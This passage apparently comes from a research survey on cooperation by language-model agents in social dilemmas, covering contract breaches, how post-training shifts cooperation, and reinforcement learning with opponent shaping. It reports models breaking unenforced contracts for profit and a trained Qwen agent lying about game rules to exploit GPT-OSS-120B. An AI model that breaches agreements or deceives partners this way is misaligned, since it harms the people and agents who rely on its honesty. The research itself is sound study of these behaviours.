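In CoopEval, the program tracks every action and transfers the points automatically, so players can't break a signed contract. A promise to cooperate alone would leave the payoffs unchanged, so defection would still be the dominant action.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games in which each player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. However, the researchers assigned the announcements, so a model may not have treated them as its own promises, and some of the departures helped the player without harming the group.

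A stricter test uses contracts that the players understand to be binding but nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played a catering supplier or its customer over 11 weeks of payments and deliveries. The partner was a program that kept to the contract unless the model broke it first. When told to maximize their own payoff, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role.

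GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest breach rate, when acting as a customer. It typically withheld the last payment after all the goods had arrived, when it had nothing more to gain by paying. This earned it about 6% more than a customer program that kept to the contract. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches.

The models broke far fewer contracts when they were forbidden to breach first or told that they would deal with the same partner again. They also earned less, so a user who cares only about profit has a reason to leave such instructions out. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable compliance will need real institutional incentives.

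Automatic enforcement of agreements helped the players in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), where two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares and each may need the other to pay for some of its moves. Without contracts, players failed to make 32% of the payments they promised, sometimes because they had run out of chips to pay with. When they could negotiate a contract that a program then carried out, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

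The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract that the program carried out, and 46% with one written in ordinary language, where another model judged which moves it covered. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal. But players with an ordinary-language contract proposed fewer than half as many further deals as players whose contract the program carried out. When they turned a deal down, they nearly always said the contract already covered what they needed.

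## How cooperation changes from pretraining to the finished model

Affonso suspected that training after pretraining explains why some developers' models cooperate more than others, but could not test this. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues looked for the effect of each stage by comparing a base model, an SFT version and a later version from each of seven model families. All the models are small and open, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

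### Seven families at three stages

In four of the families, the later stage is direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favor the preferred answer in each pair. In InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, it is RL with a reward learned from human preferences. In DeepSeekMath, it is RL on mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues call all seven later versions "aligned", although training on mathematics has little to do with human values.

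Every version played seven games: the public goods game, the volunteer's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a three-player trust game, a donation game, a game in which players take from a shared resource, and an assurance game. In the assurance game, a kind of stag hunt, joining a project pays only if enough others join. The models made one-shot decisions and also played 200-round games against copies of themselves, seeing either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. The prompts for the repeated games gave the model the goal of maximizing its long-run payoff.

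The table shows averages across the seven families when 40 past rounds were visible. Most figures are cooperation rates in percent. For the traveler's dilemma, the figure is the number a player named, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest allowed and 100 the highest.

| Game | Base | After SFT | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Donation game | 54 | 14 | 10 |
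| Volunteer's dilemma | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance game | 87 | 76 | 78 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 39 | 67 | 62 |

Average cooperation was lower after SFT in all five two-choice games in the table and in the trust game. Groups of trained models therefore earned fewer points on average in the public goods and donation games. But trained models named higher numbers in the traveler's dilemma, which is the more cooperative choice, so greater selfishness alone does not explain the changes.

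### Very different base models behind one average

The fall was largest in the donation game. Each of three players starts a round with 2 points and can give up some of them to benefit the other two. At the highest return tested, the other two together receive 2.4 times what the giver gives up, so if a player gives up 0.6 points, each of the others gets 0.72. Everyone finishes with 2.84 points if all three give and with 2 if nobody does, but a player always finishes with 0.6 points more by not giving.

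At this return, the average cooperation rate was 54.3% for base models, 15.9% after SFT and 11.7% at the later stage. The results for each family, in percent, show that the base-model average describes no particular model well. The last column gives the base model's average number in the traveler's dilemma, on the same scale as before.

| Base model (later version, if renamed) | Donation game, base | After SFT | Later stage | Traveler's dilemma, base |
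|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.7 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 95.9 | 12.0 | 5.8 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 91.4 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | 47.1 | 31.6 | 19.0 | 32 |
| InternLM2 7B | 43.0 | 37.7 | 41.1 | 36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 86 |
| Qwen3 8B (Nemotron-Cascade) | 1.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 58 |

Three base models almost always gave, two gave a little less than half the time, and two almost never gave. The average fell mainly because training made the first three give less often.

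This pattern is even clearer in the public goods game, where the same three base models contributed at least 98% of the time and SFT lowered their rates by an average of about 62 percentage points. In the other four families, SFT raised contributions by an average of 11 points. Liu and colleagues calculate that differences between families account for 91% of the variation in SFT's effect in this game, and differences between payoff settings for 9%. A different selection of seven families could therefore have produced a very different average.

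The three most cooperative base models probably weren't acting out of concern for the group. SmolLM2 chose the cooperative action more than 99% of the time in all five two-choice games in the first table, whatever the payoffs. In the traveler's dilemma, however, it named numbers close to the lowest allowed, which is the least cooperative choice. A habit of picking options in a certain position could produce both results.

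The payoffs also seemed to have little effect on how often the Mistral and InternLM2 base models contributed. In the public goods game, Mistral contributed 48% to 49% of the time at every return, and InternLM2 35% to 38%. The models may have understood the incentives poorly, but Liu and colleagues report no test that asked them to explain the payoffs.

The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models behaved more like self-interested players who understood the rules. They rarely donated in the donation game, but at least 90% of the time they joined the assurance project, where joining is the best choice if the others join too. OLMo 3 volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering cost one-eighth of the benefit, but only 30% when it cost seven-eighths. So a base model can respond to incentives without any training after pretraining.

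Pretraining can also produce a cooperative tendency. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* compared Llama-3-8B with its base model and found that the late internal shift towards cooperation existed before instruction tuning, which then changed it. The shift depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", so it is poor evidence of concern for other players.

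### The effect of a longer history at each stage

The main result of *COOPSHIFT* is that the memory curse, the drop in cooperation when models see a longer history, is larger after training. When the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 40, average cooperation in the six two-choice games fell by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 at the later stage. Cooperation fell in all seven families at both trained stages, but five of the seven base models cooperated at least as much with the longer history.

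About 70% of the added decline was already present by the end of SFT, so the examples of good answers used at that stage may matter more than the later rewards. The added decline averaged 6.9 points by then, but with only seven families, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 13.7. It grew by another 2.8 points from SFT to the later stage, and the interval for that increase includes zero.

The direction of the change after SFT also differed between families. With a longer history, OLMo 3's base model gained 1.7 points, but its SFT version lost 13.5. InternLM2's base model lost 7.6 points, and its SFT version lost only 2.3.

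Liu and colleagues conclude that training after pretraining amplifies the memory curse. For some models, training may instead have made them respond to the history in the first place, because a model that almost always chooses the same action has no decline to amplify. SFT increased the decline by an average of 10 points in the three families whose base models nearly always cooperated, compared with 5 points in the other four. The 5-point increase is still consistent with amplification, but it is an average over only four families, and InternLM2's result contradicts that conclusion.

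The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training may change how readily a model stops cooperating after a defection and how readily it resumes, which could strengthen the cycle of retaliation behind the memory curse.

Some of the fall in cooperation could also come from models following the instruction to maximize long-run payoff more closely after SFT, since base models may not follow it reliably. But a self-interested player has good reason to cooperate in these games. In the donation game, if the total benefit to others is R times what the giver gives up, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain giving when the chance of another round is at least 1/R. That threshold is 42% at the highest return and 91% at the lowest, both below the 99% chance the models were told. If the trained models defected to earn more, they usually earned less as a group.

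### Do trained models understand the payoffs better?

Liu and colleagues also varied how attractive cooperation was by testing four values of one payoff in each game, such as the cost of volunteering or the return on a contribution. They then fitted a straight line to the cooperation rates. The table shows how many percentage points the line falls from the most to the least favorable value for cooperation.

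| Game | Base | After SFT | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 2.9 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Shared resource | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Donation game | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 9.8 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Assurance game | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |

The trained versions responded more to the payoffs in every game, though sometimes only slightly. In the public goods game, Llama 3.1's base model contributed about 98% of the time at every return. After SFT, it contributed 51% of the time at the highest return and 26% at the lowest. A model has to use the payoffs in some way to produce that pattern, so it is reasonable evidence that SFT made Llama 3.1 more sensitive to them.

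The averages again obscure differences between model families. In the volunteer's dilemma, OLMo 3 had the strongest response of any base model, and SFT reduced its fitted response from 49 points to 15. In the other families, SFT raised the average response from about 3 points to 9.

The donation game best separates concern for others from concern about one's own cost, because changing the return changes the other players' gains but not the giver's cost. When the return fell from 2.4 to 1.1, trained models gave about 2 percentage points less, though SmolLM2's SFT version gave slightly more. These results show little sign that training made the models weigh other players' gains more heavily. But most trained models gave so rarely that their rates had little room to fall.

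A model can also react to payoffs without understanding them. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. A player who cares only about the stated points should play exactly as before, because scaling doesn't change how the options compare.

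Five commercial models played copies of themselves in five languages, and each model's cooperation rate varied across the ten scales. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Qwen3-235B, 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 64 for Grok 4.20, whose rate ranged from 27% to 91%. Some gap would appear by chance, but randomly shuffling the scale labels rarely or never produced gaps this large.

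People also change their behavior with the size of the stakes, so these results don't prove that the models misread the game. They show that finished models can react strongly to the size of the payoffs even when the incentives are the same. Oddly, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative" in games where no payoff exceeded 1. Han and colleagues did not test base models, so their results don't show which stage of training produces these reactions.

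### One-shot tests and the last round

Testing a new version of a model with single decisions can give the wrong impression of how it will play a repeated game. In *COOPSHIFT*, the later versions contributed 8.6 percentage points more than the SFT versions in the one-shot public goods game, but 0.8 points less in repeated play with 40 visible rounds.

The volunteer's dilemma showed the most consistent reversal between one-shot and repeated play. The later versions volunteered 2.7 points more than the SFT versions in one-shot decisions but 7.3 points less in repeated play, and the difference shifted in the same direction in all seven families. The shared-resource game also showed a reversal on average, but two families shifted the other way.

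The near-zero difference in the repeated public goods game came from large effects that cancelled out. DeepSeekMath's contributions fell from about 36% after SFT to 4% after RL on mathematics, while Zephyr's rose from 54% to 89% after preference optimization. But preference optimization lowered Tülu 3's contributions from 38% to 30%, so the type of training alone doesn't explain these changes.

Liu and colleagues also gave all the versions the same prepared records of past play and asked for one decision. In some prompts, they told the model that this was the final round. In others, they told it that there was a 99% chance of another round, that actions would be visible in future rounds, and that the goal was to maximize long-run points.

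In the shared-resource game, the second prompt increased restraint by 6 percentage points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 at the later stage. In the traveler's dilemma, it lowered the numbers that models named by 8, 11 and 18 points at the same stages. That seems to be the wrong direction, because future rounds should make high numbers easier to sustain. The stronger responses after training may therefore not reflect growing strategic understanding. The instruction to maximize points may have encouraged the trained models to undercut their partners, but the experiment changed that instruction together with the chance of another round, so it can't separate their effects.

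In the public goods game, telling models that a round was the last had almost no effect on average. Across all versions and records, they contributed 74% of the time in a stated final round and 73% when the game might continue. A player who wants only points should never contribute in a final round. This cooperation is hard to interpret because the prompt asked for an action without a written rationale, and many of the prepared records showed partners cooperating.

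Liu and colleagues also tested the SFT and later versions with records from real public goods games, which they showed in some prompts and hid in others. Even in a stated final round, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 percentage points after SFT and 12 at the later stage. The models were therefore responding to past behavior even when it could not affect their best choice, which resembles retaliation. However, hiding the records also shortened the prompt, and effects varied widely between model families.

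### One model through seven stages

Stopping the comparison after three stages can also mislead, because many developers continue training after preference optimization. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven versions, from the Qwen3 base model to the final release, using slightly different payoffs from those in the main experiment. The table gives the average percentage of cooperation in the six two-choice games and the percentage-point change when the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 40.

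| Training just completed | One-shot | Repeated, 40 visible rounds | Change with longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 57.8 | 54.5 | −6.4 |
| SFT | 39.0 | 45.8 | −10.6 |
| RL on human preferences | 50.6 | 38.7 | −19.9 |
| RL on following instructions | 66.1 | 55.9 | −11.7 |
| RL on mathematics | 63.4 | 57.5 | −11.6 |
| RL on programming problems | 59.9 | 55.5 | −7.5 |
| RL on software repair | 60.4 | 54.3 | −10.4 |

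RL on human preferences raised cooperation in one-shot decisions but lowered it in repeated play with a long history. The next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, raised cooperation in repeated play by 17 percentage points. None of the later stages reversed that gain. The final model cooperated about as often as the base model, although a longer history still reduced its cooperation somewhat more than the base model's.

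The main experiment used the version trained on human preferences, which had the lowest cooperation rate in the sequence. If it had used the final release, this family would have shown almost no fall from the base model. The main comparison also used versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from before their developers' last stage of RL. The reported falls therefore apply to particular stages of training, and cooperation may have risen again in the finished models.

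Higher cooperation did not come with a stronger response to payoffs. In five of the games, the fitted fall in cooperation in response to payoffs shrank from 12.6 points to 0.8 when the model learned to follow instructions more closely. It returned to 12.6 after training on programming problems, while the cooperation rate barely changed. These estimates come from five runs each and are imprecise, but they suggest that a developer could raise the cooperation rate while making the model less responsive to payoffs.

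The effects of a type of training may also depend on the model's earlier training. RL on mathematics hardly changed Nemotron's cooperation, yet it nearly eliminated DeepSeekMath's contributions to the public goods game. The two models had different earlier training, but Liu and colleagues also did not apply the same mathematics training to both.

### Base models as predictors of people

Other comparisons measure how well a model predicts people's choices, rather than how the model itself plays. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, gave 120 pairs of base and tuned models records of games people had played. At each decision, they compared the probability the model assigned to each option with what the person did.

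In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people's choices better than the tuned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. These included 81 of the 94 comparisons that used Akata and colleagues' data on human choices in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes. In one-shot games, the tuned model did better in 57 of 71 pairs. The same switch occurred within bargaining games, where tuned models did better in the first round (61 to 32) and base models did better from the second round on (82 to 4).

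As in *COOPSHIFT*, a result from one-shot games did not carry over to repeated ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training moves models towards behavior that human raters approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and away from the retaliation and bluffing that develop over many rounds. Their one-shot results support a somewhat different account, because tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28 for base models. The word "normative" covers both standards, even though they conflict in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is defection but raters would presumably approve of cooperation.

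In *COOPSHIFT*, trained models cooperate little, which fits a move towards the equilibrium better than a move towards approved behavior. But a move towards the equilibrium doesn't explain why they name high numbers in the traveler's dilemma, where the equilibrium is to name the lowest number.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using data from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants in total. Base models predicted people's responses better than versions tuned to follow instructions, to reason or to process images. The standardized differences were small (0.11, 0.14 and 0.07, respectively) but appeared in all three model families tested.

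Tuned models tend to give more predictable answers, which could make them miss the variety in human behavior. Binz and colleagues tested whether this alone explained why tuned models predicted people worse than pretrained models did. If so, the tuned models' most likely answer should still have matched people's choices at least as often as the pretrained models' did, but it matched less often. Fine-tuning on records of human experiments had the opposite effect. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people better even in new tasks, with a standardized improvement of 0.28.

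A model can predict people well without being cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma where most people defect, a perfect predictor would assign a high probability to defection, and it would have no stake in the result. So these studies can't show whether base models are more generous than tuned ones, but they support the view that later training changes how models respond to social situations.

In other areas too, the direction of that change depends on the model family. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on conflicts between personal preferences and cultural norms. Tuning moved Llama and, slightly, Qwen towards allowing personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following norms.

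It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest current models. The difference that Binz and colleagues measured grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, and base models' advantage in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games was larger in bigger models. Both trends suggest that results from older or smaller models may understate how much training now affects models' predictions of human behavior. It is unknown whether training's effect on cooperation has also grown, and outside researchers can't repeat the *COOPSHIFT* comparison on closed models whose base versions are unavailable.

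## Reinforcement learning on game payoffs

RL on mathematics problems or human preferences changes cooperation only as a side effect. Researchers can also train a model on a social dilemma directly, using the points it earns as the reward. A company could do something similar without intending to, for example by rewarding a negotiating agent for the value of its deals.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open models with reinforcement learning on the payoffs of three two-player games. Every model family they tested ended up defecting. They then adapted a method that takes the partner's payoff into account. In most runs, it produced agents that cooperated with each other and were hard to exploit.

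### Why rewarding an agent's own payoff leads to defection

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it earns more reward than expected. When two agents learn at the same time, the simplest approach is naive learning, in which each agent treats the other as a fixed part of its environment.

Suppose two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each currently cooperates about half the time. If an agent defects, it gains 2 points when its partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 when its partner defects (1 instead of 0), an average of 1.5.

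However, the partner may respond to defection by cooperating less in the next round. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to an agent that cooperates and 4 to one that defects, or 3.5 on average. If a point in the next round counts for 90% of a point now, that average is worth 3.15 points now. Defecting gains an average of 1.5 points in the current round, so it earns more overall unless it makes the partner at least 48 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the next round (1.5/3.15).

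An untrained partner may well respond less strongly than that, and then both agents learn to defect more. An agent could prevent this by copying its partner's moves, because the partner would then no longer gain by defecting. But copying would benefit the agent only after the partner had learned to cooperate, and an update that treats the partner as fixed leaves out that benefit.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that small, randomly initialized agents learned to defect with high probability in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. But *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) found that differences in learning rates could determine whether a population of simple learners ended in unconditional defection or stable cooperation. Language models might also behave differently, because they start with cooperative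 habits from earlier training.

### Three games

Piche and colleagues' first game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. They called the actions A and B and left out the game's name.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both players can see all the values. They request a quantity of each item at the same time. If their requests for an item add up to more than ten, they share it in proportion to their requests.

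In one possible round, hats are worth 10 points each to Alice and 1 to Bob, books are worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and balls are worth 1 to both. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books, and they split the balls equally, each earns 105 points. If both ask for everything, they split every pile equally and each earns 60.

Trust-and-Split, the third game, adds conversation and private information. Each player sees only their own hand, which is rock, paper or scissors. Each round has ten coins, worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message and then asks for a number of coins. The players see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

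The pair earns the most when both players tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. Each player wins about half the time, so both then average 50 points a round. A player who defects asks for all ten coins whatever their hand. The table gives the average payoffs calculated from the rules, with the player's first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
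|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| Player defects | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

Defecting gains the player only 2.5 points a round and reduces the partner's score by 25, but it is still the dominant action in a single round.

### How the agents learn

Piche and colleagues adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method for language models. In standard GRPO, a model answers the same prompt several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. This would take too much compute in a ten-round game, because every prompt includes the whole conversation so far, and there are too many different conversations to sample several answers for each.

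The researchers instead had the agents play several complete games from the same random seed, so every game had the same hands and values. They then estimated each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent could have expected in that situation. They took the points the agent earned from the round of the action onward and subtracted the average for the same rounds in the other games. Later points counted for less.

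Suppose an agent earns 300 points from round 6 onward in one game and 200 in each of three others. Its advantage in round 6 is 100 in the first game (300 − 200) and about −33 in each of the others (200 − 233). Training makes what it wrote in round 6 of the first game more likely and what it wrote in round 6 of the others less likely.

This removes differences due to lucky hands, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one move. By round 6, the games in a group have different histories, so an agent may earn more simply because the players were already cooperating.

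### Every model family ends in greedy play

The researchers trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself and received its own points as its reward. In all three games, every family ended at about the payoff for mutual defection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above that level and drifted down to it. In the two harder games, the Qwen models briefly did better before their payoffs fell, while Llama and Gemma started with low payoffs and moved straight to greedy play. The fixed length of the games probably doesn't explain the result, because training with a random number of rounds made no difference.

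Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found the same drift toward defection in a separate experiment, reported in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained pairs of Gemma 2 2B models to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, rewarding each model with its own payoff. In all five runs, both models ended up defecting, and each earned 1 point a round instead of the 3 it would have earned if both had cooperated.

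In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partners also asked for all the coins regardless of what they heard.

Lying did appear when the partner was more trusting. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, which used low reasoning effort and did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to earn more at its partner's expense. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, which made its hand appear to win, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. Each such lie could gain Qwen at most 10 points, because the coins were worth only 1 point each to it, but could deprive its partner of up to 100.

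The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS-120B is too cooperative, but it also failed to check a rule it almost certainly knew. In the example they print, the model did arithmetic and never considered that its partner might be lying. More reasoning might have prevented this, but they tested the model only at low reasoning effort. They found a similar pattern with GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, but in a single run.

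These results still matter for companies that deploy a fixed model, because a much smaller model learned to exploit one in about 56 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Rewarding the total payoff

An obvious remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both players' payoffs. Piche and colleagues tried this in Trust-and-Split. Two agents trained this way earned an average of 49.9 points each, almost the maximum of 50. But against agents that had learned to defect by training on their own payoffs, they earned only 17.5, while their opponents earned 50.6.

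The reward gives these agents little reason to resist a partner's demands. When an agent holds the losing hand and its partner asks for everything, the pair earns 100 points if the agent asks for nothing and 55 if it asks for everything too. Retaliation lowers the total in that round, so it could help only by changing the partner's later behavior. In training, the partner had the same reward and its behavior never needed correcting.

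The 17.5 is lower than the 25 that would result from always cooperating with a defector, so the agents must have given up some coins even when they held the winning hand. Perhaps the two kinds of agent had learned to use messages differently.

A shared reward makes more sense when agents have the same goal. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), for example, all the language models in a team learn from one collective reward. But when an agent deals with other people's agents, they may not share its goal.

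### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

Opponent shaping addresses the problem by making each agent's training account for how its behavior affects what its partner will learn. Each agent still pursues its own payoff. The "opponent" can be any partner, not just an adversary.

Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected payoff, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA learner changes it to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is agent 2's next learning step. That step depends on agent 1's behavior, so agent 1 can try to steer it.

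In the earlier example, defection no longer benefits a player when it reduces the other player's chance of cooperating by at least 48 percentage points. Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA learner has an incentive to create such a penalty for its partner, because the penalty would make the partner's next update favor cooperation. When both agents used LOLA, they learned tit-for-tat without being instructed to.

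The original LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters, or at least a model of the partner's behavior. It also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation required also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

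### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a partner that takes much less computation. They assume that the partner wants to maximize its own payoff and chooses actions more often when they are worth more to it. Agent 1 should therefore treat the partner well after a choice that turned out well for agent 1, so that the choice becomes worth more to the partner, and treat it badly after a choice that turned out badly.

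The method puts this idea into the weight that training gives to agent 1's action in round t:

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [sum over all earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) × A₁(k)]

A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the advantages of agent 1 and its partner in round t. Ordinary RL uses only A₁(t). The sum in brackets records how well things have recently gone for agent 1, with γ below 1 so that older rounds count less. The strength of the added term is set by β. The action becomes more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

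For simplicity, let β and γ both equal 1. Suppose a kind action has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +1 for the partner, and a selfish action has the opposite values.

| Agent 1's action | Sum of agent 1's past advantages | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | +2 | −1 + (1 × 2) | +1 |
| Kind | −2 | −1 + (1 × −2) | −3 |
| Selfish | +2 | 1 + (−1 × 2) | −1 |
| Selfish | −2 | 1 + (−1 × −2) | +3 |

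Ordinary RL would discourage the kind action in both cases. With the added term, training encourages it after a good history, even though agent 1 gives something up, and discourages it more strongly than ordinary RL would after a bad one.

This leads towards tit-for-tat because an agent's past advantages depend largely on what its partner did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 3 or 5 points when the partner cooperates and 0 or 1 when the partner defects. Duque and colleagues found that small networks trained with this method learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. They also proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two players' advantages.

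Piche and colleagues combined this weight with their group-based estimates of advantage. They also had each agent play about half its training games against earlier versions of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its latest version. Training requires the partner's advantages, which a developer has when both players are copies of its own model. Once trained, the agent needs only the information an ordinary player has.

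If β, the strength of the added term, is too small, the agents tend to become greedy, as in ordinary RL. If it is too large, they can raise the added term by making their own advantages negative. The researchers chose 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split.

### How the trained agents played

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B eight times on each game, with a different random seed each time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperated. Against a program that always defected, they lost points in the first round and then defected too.

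The table gives average points per round in the other two games. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors were simple programs. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were agents trained on the total payoff, and the defectors were agents trained on their own payoff. The figure of 127.5 follows from the rules, and the rest are published averages.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
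| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The agents resisted exploitation in both games. Against defectors, they earned within about 1.5 points of what two defectors earn, whereas pure cooperators lost much more. When the agents played each other, they did less well than pairs of pure cooperators but much better than pairs of defectors.

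These averages combine successful and failed runs. In each of these two games, two of the eight runs ended at about the payoff for mutual defection. If those two runs ended at exactly that payoff, the other six averaged about 119 of a possible 127.5 in Split No-Comm and 46 of a possible 50 in Trust-and-Split. The method therefore seems to bring payoffs close to the maximum in the runs where it succeeds.

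The failed runs may also explain some of the apparent exploitation of cooperators. Piche and colleagues describe their agents as partly exploitative towards unconditional cooperators. But if the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split played like the trained defectors, the six successful agents earned about 43 points and their cooperative partners about 44. The same estimate for Split No-Comm gives about 131 points for the agents and 114 for the cooperators, so the successful agents probably took some advantage of cooperators in that game, which a player using tit-for-tat would not do.

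In one printed game of Trust-and-Split, an agent called Alice asked for more than her share in round 7 after Bob had asked for more than his. She cooperated again in round 9, after Bob had done the same. Instructing the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games, where a player first has to judge what counts as cooperation.

### Which parts of the method matter

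Piche and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and ran each version three times. The table shows the average payoff of agents playing against themselves.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
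| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games. Without it, every run became greedy, which is good evidence that the term caused the cooperation. Playing against earlier versions of the model mattered in Split No-Comm, and the group baseline mattered in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make payoffs much noisier.

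The prisoner's dilemma result also suggests that the agents cooperated to the end. Two agents that cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth would average 2.8 points per round, less than the 2.96 the researchers measured.

### Training a new agent against the finished one

A fixed strategy may do well against familiar partners and still have a weakness that a new learner can find. Piche and colleagues tested for such a weakness by training new agents against Advantage Alignment agents that had finished training, rewarding the new agents only for their own payoffs. Over eight runs, the new agents learned to cooperate and did not earn more than their partners.

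A self-interested learner should learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner. The new agent can do this even if it treats its partner as fixed, because the partner's strategy already makes defection unprofitable.

The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is limited evidence about the training method. The Advantage Alignment agents had trained extensively on Trust-and-Split, whereas GPT-OSS-120B had not trained on it at all, and experience alone may make a player harder to exploit. An agent trained to demand everything would also be hard to exploit. The more important result is that the new learners ended up cooperating, because a partner that always defects would have taught them to defect.

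The researchers note that these tests do not guarantee the agents' performance against the worst possible opponent. They also trained separate agents for each game, so the results don't show whether an agent that learns to reciprocate in one game will do so in another.

### Unreliable training

Some runs failed because the training program and the program that generated the model's text began to assign different probabilities to the same words. This mismatch led to bad updates, and the model's language drifted until its output often broke the required format.

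Agents trained with this method may also have difficulty recovering from greedy play. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term has no effect once the players have reached a Nash equilibrium. This prevents the term from disturbing stable cooperation, but mutual defection is an equilibrium too. The method can steer agents away from defection early in training, but not once both defect all the time.

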